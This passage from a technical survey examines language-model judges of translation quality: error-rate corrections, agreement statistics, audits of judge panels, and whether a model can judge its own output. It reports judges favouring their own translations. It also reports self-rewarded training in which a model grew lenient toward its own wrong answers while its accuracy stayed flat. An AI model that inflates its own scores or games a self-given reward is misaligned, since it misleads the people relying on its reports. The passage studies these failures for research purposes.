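The uncorrected rate has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval does not contain the true accuracy in either language. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the 100 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to measure accuracy directly. PPI++ does best, but the gain is modest.

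Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses such gains as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

In this formula, m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of candidates, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Combined with the judge's labels, the 100 human labels give the same precision as 152 human labels alone in language A and 118 in language B. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to use a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and not to use one if it is below 0.2. By this rule, the judge is barely useful in language A, where ρ² is 0.38, and not useful in language B, where it is 0.17.

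A much better judge can make the Rogan–Gladen correction worthwhile too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when it is better than using human labels alone, assuming the judge can label unlimited candidates. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction is better only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition for the correction to be better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

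The main advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can still work when the translator's accuracy changes. Suppose a new version of language A's translator is 85% accurate, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The acceptance rate rises to 86.75%, which the formula converts to 85%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels still subtracts 8.5 points and gives about 78%. But a new version may make different kinds of errors, and then the old specificity no longer applies. Checking this requires new human labels, which are most of the expense that reusing the old ones was meant to avoid.

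### Choosing what people label

All these methods depend on how researchers choose the candidates for human labeling. They must either draw the sample at random or reweight it to match the judge's actual proportions of acceptances and rejections. Reweighting is needed, for example, when a researcher oversamples the judge's rejections because incorrect candidates are scarce. Suppose people label 50 accepted and 50 rejected candidates in language A. Without reweighting, the researcher would estimate a sensitivity of about 0.84 and a specificity of about 0.85, instead of the true 0.95 and 0.60. The correction would then turn the acceptance rate of 78.5% into an accuracy of 92%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

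Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same labels that later measure its errors, because this makes the judge look more accurate than it would be on new candidates. The recommended minimum is 15 randomly chosen human labels per condition, though 30 is preferable. In a translation study, a condition would be one translator in one language. These numbers are enough for valid estimates but not for precise ones. With 30 labels in language A, the PPI++ interval would still extend about 13 points on either side of the estimate.

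Sentences from the same document share vocabulary and subject matter, so a judge that misunderstands one may misunderstand several, and 100 such sentences carry less information than 100 unrelated ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs when it calculates its intervals. Each of its 10,000 rounds also draws new values for sensitivity and specificity, so the final interval includes the uncertainty in both. A translation study could likewise resample whole documents.

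No correction removes the annotators' own mistakes. Each estimates the accuracy that those people would have reported had they labeled everything.

### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

Researchers usually report how well the judge agrees with humans before correcting for its errors. Agreement figures depend heavily on how many candidate translations are correct. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are correct, and the judge accepts 88 of those and 7 of the 10 incorrect ones. It agrees with the human labels on 91% of candidates, even though it rejects only 3 of the 10 incorrect ones.

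| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: correct** | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| **Human: incorrect** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the humans on 91 candidates. But sensitivity is 0.98 and specificity is only 0.30, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.64. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%, so

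kappa = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.36

With so many correct candidates, two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even without reading the translations. Chance agreement is 86%, so the judge's 91% agreement is only 5 points above chance, out of a possible 14. If half the candidates were correct and the judge accepted half, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

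*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how the balance of "yes" and "no" ratings affects kappa, using two examiners who gave the same rating to 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the shared ratings were "yes" and one was "no", but 0.77 when they were split 27 to 26. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the problem affects all measures of this type, including Fleiss' kappa, which can be used with more than two raters.

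A low kappa can mean a poor judge, a set of candidates that are mostly correct or mostly incorrect, or both. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 agrees with humans 90% of the time, regardless of how many candidates are correct. But its kappa is 0.80 when half of them are correct, 0.59 when 90% are, and 0.14 when 99% are. Kappa can therefore differ between a language with good translations and one with bad translations even if the judge is equally accurate in both.

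Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by balanced accuracy for two reasons. It doesn't depend on the share of correct candidates, and it equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges by how much of a true gap they preserve. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. However, each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model. A judge with high balanced accuracy averaged over several translators can still be lenient towards one of them.

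It also needs enough incorrect candidates. The specificity of 0.30 in the table above is based on ten incorrect candidates, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.60. Balanced accuracy could therefore range from about 0.54 to 0.79, even before allowing for uncertainty in sensitivity.

Measured accuracy needs correcting for the judge's errors even when the judge agrees closely with humans. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) found that even the judges closest to humans could be up to 5 points off when scoring a model's answers to trivia questions. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 meant that the test found a difference where none existed about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

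## Comparing the judge's labels with human labels

Several studies have compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on translations with human labels for the same translations. None reports separately how a judge does on its own output, so they are evidence about judges in general, not about self-preference. Their results vary widely, depending on which errors count and how the researchers chose the translations that people labeled.

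### Two audits of translations from Pali

In the Pali audit, Metzger and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 1,700 passages into English. The judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, came from three other developers. Each judge saw the source, three published human translations and one candidate, but not the translator's name. It labeled the candidate a valid variation, a minor error or a major error, where "major" meant that the candidate would materially mislead a reader who relied on it. A candidate counted as an error if at least two of the three judges labeled it a minor or major error, and as a major error if at least two labeled it major.

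One of the authors, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 300 candidates under the same definitions.

| | Panel: valid | Panel: minor error | Panel: major error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Author: valid** | 213 | 14 | 0 | 227 |
| **Author: minor error** | 36 | 17 | 5 | 58 |
| **Author: major error** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If any error makes a translation incorrect, the panel's sensitivity is 94% but its specificity is only 51%, and kappa is 0.496. If only major errors count, sensitivity is 98%, specificity is 67% and kappa is 0.649.

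All the panel's disagreements with the author involved minor errors, and it never labeled a major error as a valid translation or the reverse. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, a tempter figure in Buddhist scripture, promise to capture the Buddha for their father. The candidate translation, which everyone labeled a major error, had them capture their father instead.

When only major errors were counted, the panel and the author both accepted 95% of candidates. The rates matched even though the panel missed five major errors, a third of the total, because it also raised five false alarms.

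The panel's vote was no better than its best members. In the figures below, a translation with any error counts as incorrect. The figures are derived from the precision and recall that Metzger and colleagues report for each judge.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 96% | 52% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 33% | 64% |
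| Panel | 94% | 51% | 72% |

Kimi accepted two-thirds of the incorrect translations. In those cases, the panel rejected the translation only if both other judges did.

The agreement may be somewhat inflated, because the author and the judges both saw a score showing how much each candidate differed from the three human translations. A high score could have made them all more likely to label the same candidates incorrect. No second person labeled the sample, so nobody knows how often two readers of Pali would have agreed.

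The panel then labeled the 1,203 candidates that differed most from the human translations. Among these, it found major errors in 4% of GPT-5.5's translations and 28% of Grok 4.3's. The 300-item sample contains only 15 major errors across all four translators, too few to show whether the panel was equally reliable for each.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* seems to show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged translations by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3. The judges saw one human translation and no risk scores. They first labeled each candidate as valid or an error, then rated the severity of any error. The paper's author, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 candidates.

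| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit of 1,700 passages** | | | |
| Any error counts | 94% | 51% | 0.50 |
| Only major errors count | 98% | 67% | 0.65 |
| **Triage study** | | | |
| Any error counts | 67% | 97% | 0.59 |
| Only major errors count | 92% | 93% | 0.77 |

The panel in the triage study rejected a third of the translations that the author considered valid, but much of this apparent harshness comes from how the author chose the sample. Of the 500 candidates, the author chose 80 because the panel had found a major error in them, and another 100 because it had found an error where an automatic score indicated little risk. As a result, the panel had rejected 57% of the sample, but it would have rejected an estimated 12% of all 46,479 translations. Oversampling a judge's rejections makes its sensitivity look too low and its specificity too high, as in the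 earlier example of 50 accepted and 50 rejected candidates.

Reweighting the sample to a 12% rejection rate gives a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 79%. The correction is rough because the author also chose selectively among both the acceptances and the rejections. It still suggests that the panel was not especially harsh and that it caught a larger share of the errors than the panel in the audit of 1,700 passages. Stronger judges, more obvious errors or the simpler binary question could explain the difference.

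The triage study also compared a panel of strong judges with a panel from the translators' own class, using graded scores and no reference. When one translation with a major error and one without, according to the author's labels, were picked at random, the strong panel gave the one with the error a worse score 92% of the time. The peer panel did so 79% of the time, and none of its judges scored their own output. This gap matters for self-judgement, where the judge is the same model as the translator and so no stronger.

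The strong judges' figure rose from 92% to 97% when labels from the panel of models replaced the author's labels, but the same three models had produced both the scores and the labels. A judge can look better when checked against other models, or against itself in another role, than when checked against people.

### Deciding whether to publish

Norris and Yanishevsky, of the translation company Smartling, tested judges on commercial translations from English. Their nine data sets cover logistics (German, Greek and French), IT (Spanish, Indonesian, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese) and media (US Spanish and Japanese). Professional linguists had marked the errors in each translation, and a translation with at least one major or critical error counted as unpublishable. The test sets held 60 to 149 segments each, 695 in all.

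The judges received three kinds of instructions: to say how much editing a translation needed, to list its errors with severities, or to give a verdict directly. The prompts for a direct verdict included glossary terms, rules drawn from earlier labels and up to ten similar segments with their labels, so they were not zero-shot.

A jury of three to five judges then reached a joint verdict by logistic regression. For three jurors giving binary verdicts, the formula is

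p̂ = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Each x is 1 if that juror accepts the translation and 0 if it rejects it. The weights w set how much each juror's verdict counts, b is a constant added to the weighted sum, and σ is the function described earlier that turns any number into a probability. The jury accepts the translation if p̂ is above a threshold τ. Norris and Yanishevsky fitted the weights and the threshold to human labels that they had kept out of the test set.

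In logistics, the jury working from error lists had weights of 0.134 for GPT-5.2, 0.691 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.109 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with b = 0.629 and a threshold τ of 0.656. If all three reject a translation, p̂ is σ(0.629), or 0.652, just below the threshold. If only Gemini, which has the smallest weight, accepts it, p̂ rises to 0.677 and the jury accepts. This jury therefore rejects a translation only when all three members do. In IT, GPT-5.2's weight was too small to change any outcome, and the jury accepted a translation whenever at least one of the other two did.

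A weight can also be negative. On IT texts, GPT-5.4's direct verdicts had a weight of −1.285, so its acceptance counted against a translation. A majority vote would have weighted its verdicts the same as the others.

#### Reading the scores

The study reports macro-F1, which needs some care when most translations are publishable. F1 combines precision (how often the judge is right when it uses a label) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the label receive it):

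F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "publishable" and the F1 for "unpublishable". Let q be the share of translations that are truly publishable. A judge that always answers "publishable" has a precision of q and a recall of 1 for that label, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q). Its F1 for "unpublishable" is 0. The average is

macro-F1 = q / (1 + q)

which is 0.47 when q is 0.9. By the same reasoning, a judge that always answers "unpublishable" scores (1 − q)/(2 − q), or 0.09.

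The juries scored between 0.46 and 0.58, and the lowest single judge scored 0.12. Norris and Yanishevsky don't report q, but we can infer it from the results of two of the judges that gave direct verdicts.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Value of q that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.178 | 0.439 | 78% |
| IT | 0.124 | 0.462 | 86% |
| Media | 0.139 | 0.456 | 84% |

In each domain, a single value of q makes GPT-5.4's score almost exactly match that of a judge that rejects every translation, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o's score match that of a judge that accepts every translation. Probably neither model was telling good translations from bad. The prompt may have caused GPT-5.4's result, since Norris and Yanishevsky had optimised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The slightly older GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 to 0.57 when it listed errors instead.

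The best jury in each domain scored 0.582, compared with 0.44 to 0.46 for always answering "publishable", but the improvement is small in practice. With q at 86%, the precision and recall reported for the best IT jury imply that it accepted 90% of the publishable segments but also about 36 of the 48 unpublishable ones, which a company relying on it would publish. The jury's balanced accuracy was about 58%.

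Juries did not reliably beat their best member either. When the judges gave direct verdicts, the three-judge juries clearly beat their best member in logistics and media and tied with it in IT. With the other two kinds of instructions, and medium editing effort counted as publishable, juries won two of six comparisons, tied one and lost three. The tie came from the best IT jury, whose verdicts were identical to Claude Opus 4.5's. Norris and Yanishevsky emphasise that juries correct more of the leading judge's errors than they introduce, but one media jury corrected its leading judge on 8% of segments and wrongly overruled it on 18%.

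Norris and Yanishevsky didn't measure how far the linguists agreed with one another, arguing that the linguists' labels define what the company may publish. They also don't name the systems that produced the translations, so readers can't tell whether a juror judged its own output.

### Critical error detection

Critical error detection was a binary task for translation quality before language models became common judges. A program receives a source and a candidate translation, without a reference, and decides whether the candidate contains an error that seriously distorts the meaning. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, ran a competition on this task in 2021. *Results of the Quality Estimation Shared Task 2021* (2021) lists four language pairs, from English into German, Chinese, Czech and Japanese. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, 2022) describes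 the following year's competition, which had a new format and two new language pairs. WMT warned entrants that the subject matter and the annotations had changed, so scores from the two years are not comparable.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) gave language models the English–German data from both years and SynCED-EnDe, a 2025 test set that combines artificially altered translations with human checking. The zero-shot prompt asked for a binary verdict under the rule of no major or critical error. It told the model to answer "ERR" for a major error and "NOT" for a translation that was accurate or had only minor faults.

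The measure of agreement between the judge's labels and the human labels was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The shares of errors in the table come from *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study on the same data.

| | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
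|---|---|---|---|
| Translations tested | 1,000 | 17,280 | 1,000 |
| Share with a critical error | 30% | 5.5% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Best smaller network trained for the task | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Like kappa, MCC falls when one label is rare. The F1 scores that Chopra and colleagues report imply that, on the 2022 data, GPT-4o accepted about 90% of the accurate translations and caught at least 95% of the errors, for a balanced accuracy of about 93%. Its MCC was only 0.55 because accurate translations outnumbered errors by 17 to 1. GPT-4o caught some 900 errors but also rejected about 1,700 accurate translations, so about two-thirds of its rejections were wrong.

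The 2021 data were much harder to judge. GPT-4o accepted about 70% of the accurate translations and caught about two-thirds of the errors, a balanced accuracy of about 68%. Chopra and colleagues attribute the difficulty to subtler changes in meaning. Training on thousands of labeled examples raised the best score only to 0.51, so the labels may also be hard to predict because annotators would disagree about them.

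Chopra and colleagues describe SynCED-EnDe as less ambiguous than the other test sets, so the near-perfect scores on it are weak evidence of how well a judge handles subtle errors. A researcher who tested GPT-4o only on SynCED-EnDe would expect it to judge the 2021 translations much more accurately than it does.

MCC is also the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for effective human labels. GPT-4o's ρ² is 0.11 on the 2021 data, 0.30 on the 2022 data and 0.90 on SynCED-EnDe. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, the same model with the same prompt is not worth using on the first set, borderline on the second and very useful on the third.

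The prompt can make a judge much more lenient. Chopra and colleagues wrote a longer prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that listed five kinds of critical error and told the model to prefer "NOT" when uncertain. On the 2021 data, the share of errors it caught fell from roughly half to about a tenth. The prompt changed both the definition and the rule for doubtful cases, so it's unclear from this study which change mattered more.

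Very small models may be unable to tell correct translations from incorrect ones. In *How Small Can You Go?*, two models with fewer than a billion parameters had an MCC of almost exactly 0 on the 2022 data in the zero-shot setting. Their scores imply that Qwen 3-0.6B labeled nearly every translation an error and LFM2-350M accepted nearly every one. Plain accuracy would have been very low for Qwen 3-0.6B and above 90% for LFM2-350M, even though their MCCs were nearly the same.

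### An early study on trivia questions

Human labels for translations are uncertain, so it is hard to tell a judge's mistakes from the annotators'. Thakur and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by using trivia questions with short reference answers. Nine models answered 400 questions, and the judges labeled each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Human raters agreed with the majority label 98.5% of the time, so nearly every disagreement with a judge was the judge's error.

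Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa. Pi was 0.96 among the humans, and 0.87 or 0.88 between the humans and the best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59.

The study describes each judge with two numbers. P_c is the probability that the judge gives the right verdict, and P₊ is the probability that it says "correct" in the remaining cases, whatever the truth. Sensitivity and specificity follow from them:

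Se = P_c + (1 − P_c)·P₊

Sp = P_c + (1 − P_c)·(1 − P₊)

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals P_c, so P_c is the same quantity as Youden's J. For GPT-4 Turbo, P_c was 0.87 and P₊ was 0.69, which gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. For Llama-2 70B, P_c was 0.66 and P₊ was 0.99, which means it accepted almost every right answer but also a third of the wrong ones.

Most of the judges were lenient, erring more towards "correct" than "incorrect". JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, erred towards "incorrect", with a P₊ of 0.19.

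A judge's overall score doesn't show which kinds of error it tends to miss. In a sample of answers from one weak model, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. A translation that leaves out a detail may be similarly hard to catch, since everything in it is true to the source. Some judges also failed in very simple tests. Llama-2 70B often accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, and many judges sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference.

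A judge with poor agreement could still rank the nine models well. A program that only checked whether the response contained a reference answer had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking. Its errors were similar for every model, so they shifted the scores without changing the order. Gemma 2B was less consistent, scoring some models above their human marks and others far below. These models are old, and current judges would probably do better on the same questions.

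### What human labels cannot settle

Unlike most tasks, trivia has labels that people rarely dispute. In Popov and colleagues' English–Russian translation study, described earlier, a human expert found only 65% of the serious errors that two other experts marked. When labels are this uncertain, even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them and appear to make mistakes.

Suppose 80 of 100 translations are truly correct, and an annotator mislabels 4 of those 80 and 3 of the 20 incorrect ones. The annotator then labels 21 translations incorrect, but only 17 of them are. A perfect judge rejects those 17 and accepts the other 4, so its measured specificity is 81%. Annotation errors can also make the judge look better than it is, if the judge and the annotator both rely on a flawed reference and therefore agree on a wrong label.

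Using several annotators helps, but they don't always reach a majority. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, had three bilingual annotators per language check translations by the small model Qwen3-8B. The annotators also checked errors that GPT-5.2 had flagged in the model's written reasoning, which is a different task from judging the translation. A majority confirmed 93% of the flagged errors for Urdu but only 50% for Spanish. The annotators failed to reach a majority on 12 of the 247 flagged errors and 3 of the 60 translations.

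Those 60 translations are also too small a sample to estimate both sensitivity and specificity in either language. Of the 30 in Urdu, the annotators found 28 incorrect and none correct, with two ties. A judge's sensitivity can't be measured on that set, and a judge that rejected everything would appear perfect. Of the 30 in Spanish, only five were incorrect, which is too few to estimate specificity. Much larger samples can also contain too few errors. Metzger and colleagues' panel caught 10 of the 15 major errors among 300 translations, and the 95% interval for the panel's specificity runs from 42% to 85%.

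A judge could also agree closely with people on a competitor's translations and still overlook errors in its own. Testing for this requires human labels for both sets of translations, and above all enough incorrect translations in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 80% to 60%, a study needs about 80 incorrect translations from each translator. If 5% of translations contain a major error, as in Metzger and colleagues' sample, people would have to label about 1,600 translations per translator in every language tested.

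## Arguments for and against letting a model judge its own translations

Labeling enough translations to test a model's judgments of its own work is expensive, so it helps to know what kind of failure to look for. Supporters argue that judging is easier than translating, and that there may be no better judge. Critics answer that whatever caused the model to make an error can also keep it from noticing the error. Both sides can be right, as the example of an ambiguous German word shows.

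### Recognising a good translation and producing one

The noun *Kiefer* means "pine" when it is feminine and "jaw" when it is masculine. In *Die Kiefer hat einen Riss*, the article *die* and the singular verb show that the noun means "pine". A translator that overlooks this may write "The jaw has a crack in it", which is good English and plausible in a medical report.

Suppose the same model now judges that candidate, with the reference "There is a split in the pine tree." It only has to compare two English sentences and notice that a jaw isn't a tree, without working out what *Kiefer* means. The reference supplies the knowledge the model lacked when it made the error. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) supports this argument with evidence from question answering. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge answers to it accurately when they had the reference answer, and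 they showed no significant sign of favouring their own answers.

The argument assumes that the judge follows the reference. In the altered-reference experiment described earlier, GPT-5 nearly always did, but GPT-4o often did not. A model judging its own translation faces the same conflict if it has misread the source, because a correct reference contradicts its reading.

Without a reference translation, the judge has to read the German again. If the model usually knows that *die Kiefer* means "the pine" but chose the wrong word this time, a second reading can catch the slip. If it doesn't know this and reads the phrase as "the jaw" every time, it will miss its own error and also reject another translator's correct "pine".

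*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a model that scored its own translations without references. One translation into Chinese gave the athlete Zhu Yuling a different name. The model identified the mismatch when judging and scored the translation 70 out of 100. But it scored a flawless translation about an American passenger only 80, because it wrongly judged that the passenger's country was missing.

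Even strong models struggle to recognise errors when they see a translation on its own. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, took Chinese and English sentences full of idioms, slang and technical terms, and paired an expert's translation of each with a weaker machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the expert's version higher in 51% of pairs when it scored each translation separately, and in 89% when it saw both together. Ties counted as failures, so part of the difference comes from scores too coarse to separate the two translations. The test also assumed that the expert's version was always better.

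One proposed explanation is that a fluent error can look acceptable until the judge compares it with a better translation, which a reference provides. For example, "The jaw has a crack in it" is a mistranslation, but nothing in the English sentence looks wrong.

### Working out an answer before judging

A judge without a reference can first write its own, as in the experiments with questions and conversations described earlier. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives a limit on how often this can fail when answers either match exactly or don't. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate, it accepts a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Therefore

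Sp ≥ s

where Sp is the judge's specificity and s is the share of these problems, the ones with a wrong candidate, that the judge solves correctly.

The effect was large in school mathematics. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and check it, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. But the judge had a big advantage over the model that wrote the answers. Zhou had made Qwen3-4B answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and it got only about 20% of the problems right, compared with 93% when it solved them as a judge.

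A model that judges its own translations may have no such advantage. If it always reads *die Kiefer* as a jaw, then s is zero for that sentence and the limit guarantees nothing. Writing its own answer first can even make a weak judge worse. On programming problems, this made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more likely to accept wrong programs, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A sentence can also have many correct translations, so a judge can't just check for an exact match.

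This suggests using self-judgement when the model has something it lacked while translating, such as a reference, a dictionary or time to reason. Asking the same model the same question under the same conditions protects much less against errors.

### When the translator may be the best judge available

The best translator for a low-resource language may also be the model that reads it best, while an unrelated judge may barely understand it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, three open models could not write good test material in low-resource languages. Its main study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 as both translators and judges.

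Each of the three models favoured its own translations when scoring translations into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, but this bias was negligible for translations from Chinese. Self-judgement may therefore be least trustworthy for languages like Bemba and Aymara, where it is also hardest to avoid.

The right choice of judge also depends on what the verdicts are for. A publisher deciding which Aymara translations to release needs the judge that best separates correct from incorrect ones, even if that judge is the model that translated them. A researcher comparing two translators may do better with a weaker judge that treats both alike, because a judge whose specificity differs between the translators creates false differences between them.

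Self-judgement can also reduce costs, protect privacy and make results easier to reproduce. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers, keep confidential texts there, and use the same version for years. Training SSR-Zero on its own scores took about 17 hours on eight graphics processors, while training a version that also used scores from COMET took 42 hours on nine.

But most of these benefits come from using a fixed open model, and an open model other than the translator would provide them too. Only self-judgement removes the need to obtain and run a second model. Reproducible verdicts are also not necessarily accurate, since a fixed judge repeats its errors.

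### Better translations or favouritism

A model may accept more of its own translations because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by comparing each judge's choices with those of a panel of three other models. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of a similar-sized Llama model 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen's preference for its own answers was therefore no evidence of favouritism. The panel is an imperfect standard, though, because it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 choices in a separate check.

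A self-judge's acceptance rates alone are not enough to tell whether a translator has improved. If the old version accepted 80% of its own translations and the new version accepts 86% of its own, the translations may be better, or the new version may be a more lenient judge. Using the old version to judge both sets of translations rules out a change of judge, but the old version may still favour wording typical of its model family.

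In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to choose between pairs of translations without a reference. Each favoured an earlier model from its own line more than human annotators did. The proposed explanation is that training makes a model assign high probability to its own phrasing, and the model may then treat probable wording as good wording.

In support of that explanation, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that rewriting both models' answers in a common style reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. When the verdict is binary, familiarity should matter most for borderline translations. It may lead a judge to pass a slightly awkward sentence as error-free, but is less likely to make it accept "jaw" when the reference has "pine".

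### Training a translator on its own scores

Self-rewarding training uses a model's own quality scores as its reward. SSR-Zero applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B, using about 13,000 English and Chinese sentences and no reference translations. The model wrote 16 candidate translations for each sentence and scored each from 0 to 100 with a prompt adapted from GEMBA. The prompt also required a score of zero for output that was in the wrong language or contained commentary or several translations.

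The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each candidate's reward with the others for the same sentence:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the candidate's reward. Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. A depends only on differences in reward within the group, so it stays the same if the judge scores every candidate ten points too high.

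A judge's mistaken preference can make the model's translations worse. Suppose 12 candidates use "jaw" and score 95, while 4 use the correct translation, "pine", and score 90. Each "jaw" candidate then has an A of about 0.58 and each "pine" candidate an A of about −1.73, so training makes "pine" rarer. The values of A would be the same if the scores were 95 and 60, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

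SSR-Zero's translations nevertheless improved on two trained quality measures that were not part of its reward. The average of the two rose from 74.0 to 87.4 for Chinese to English, and from 75.3 to 86.4 for English to Chinese. Much of this gain came from getting an untuned model to do the task at all. On one of the measures, adding one example translation to the prompt achieved three-quarters of the gain into English and about half into Chinese. A fairer comparison is with the developer's instruction-trained version of the model, which SSR-Zero beat by 2.2 and 4.6 points.

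Human ratings also favored SSR-Zero over the instruction-trained version, but less conclusively. Two bilingual annotators rated 200 sentences in each direction. SSR-Zero averaged 85.7 into Chinese and 91.1 into English, compared with 82.9 and 89.7. Adjusted for how strictly each annotator scored, its leads were about 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations. With 200 sentences, those leads are only about 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors if the two models' ratings are independent. A paired analysis might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

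Yang, Zheng and colleagues also trained the translator with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. It scored 86.8 into English and 84.0 into Chinese, compared with 87.4 and 86.4 when the judge changed along with the translator. If the translator had only learned to produce what an increasingly lenient judge would accept, its scores on outside measures should not have been higher with the changing judge. The researchers suggest that learning to translate also made the model a better judge.

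Supplying references during training made little consistent difference, raising the score for translation into English by 0.4 points and lowering the score for translation into Chinese by 1.1. The published figures for training on COMET alone can't be used for comparison because they are identical in every column to those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, presumably through a copying error.

The gains in low-resource languages were very uneven. On one measure, the score for translation from English into Kazakh rose from 16 to 79, but the score for Gujarati rose only from 15 to 23. This would make sense if self-scoring brings out knowledge a model already has but can't add knowledge it lacks.

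Late in training, SSR-Zero also began to put its Chinese translations in quotation marks. This lowered their scores on the outside measures, but the model's own scores evidently did not stop it. The version that also learned from COMET did not add the quotation marks. Stray quotation marks are a minor fault, but a more serious error could spread in the same way if the judge did not penalize it.

Zhou found a much more serious failure in mathematics. When Qwen3-4B learned from its own accept-or-reject verdicts, its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the accuracy of its answers stayed near 20%. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 35% to 9%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of favourable verdicts, the acceptance rate did not rise in this way.

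Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training. The share they accepted rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for two larger Qwen models, 15 for a Gemma model and 9 for a Llama model. This fits the idea that related models share more mistakes, although the Gemma model's share was already 76% and had less room to rise. Requiring three judges, one from each family, to all accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

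The inflation was smaller, about 9 to 13 points, when Zhou let the models reason and they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, because a lenient judge then has fewer wrong answers to accept. SSR-Zero did not visibly collapse, but nobody reports how the share of its own errors it rejected changed during training.

Some later methods take the reward from elsewhere:

- *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) combines two outside scorers. One is a version of COMET that needs no reference. The other, LaBSE, compares meaning across languages and is there to guard against fluent but unfaithful translations.
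- *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model translate its output back into the source language and rewards similarity to the original. This may miss a consistent misreading. "The jaw has a crack in it" could return as *Der Kiefer hat einen Riss*, which differs from the source only in its first word.

### What each argument predicts

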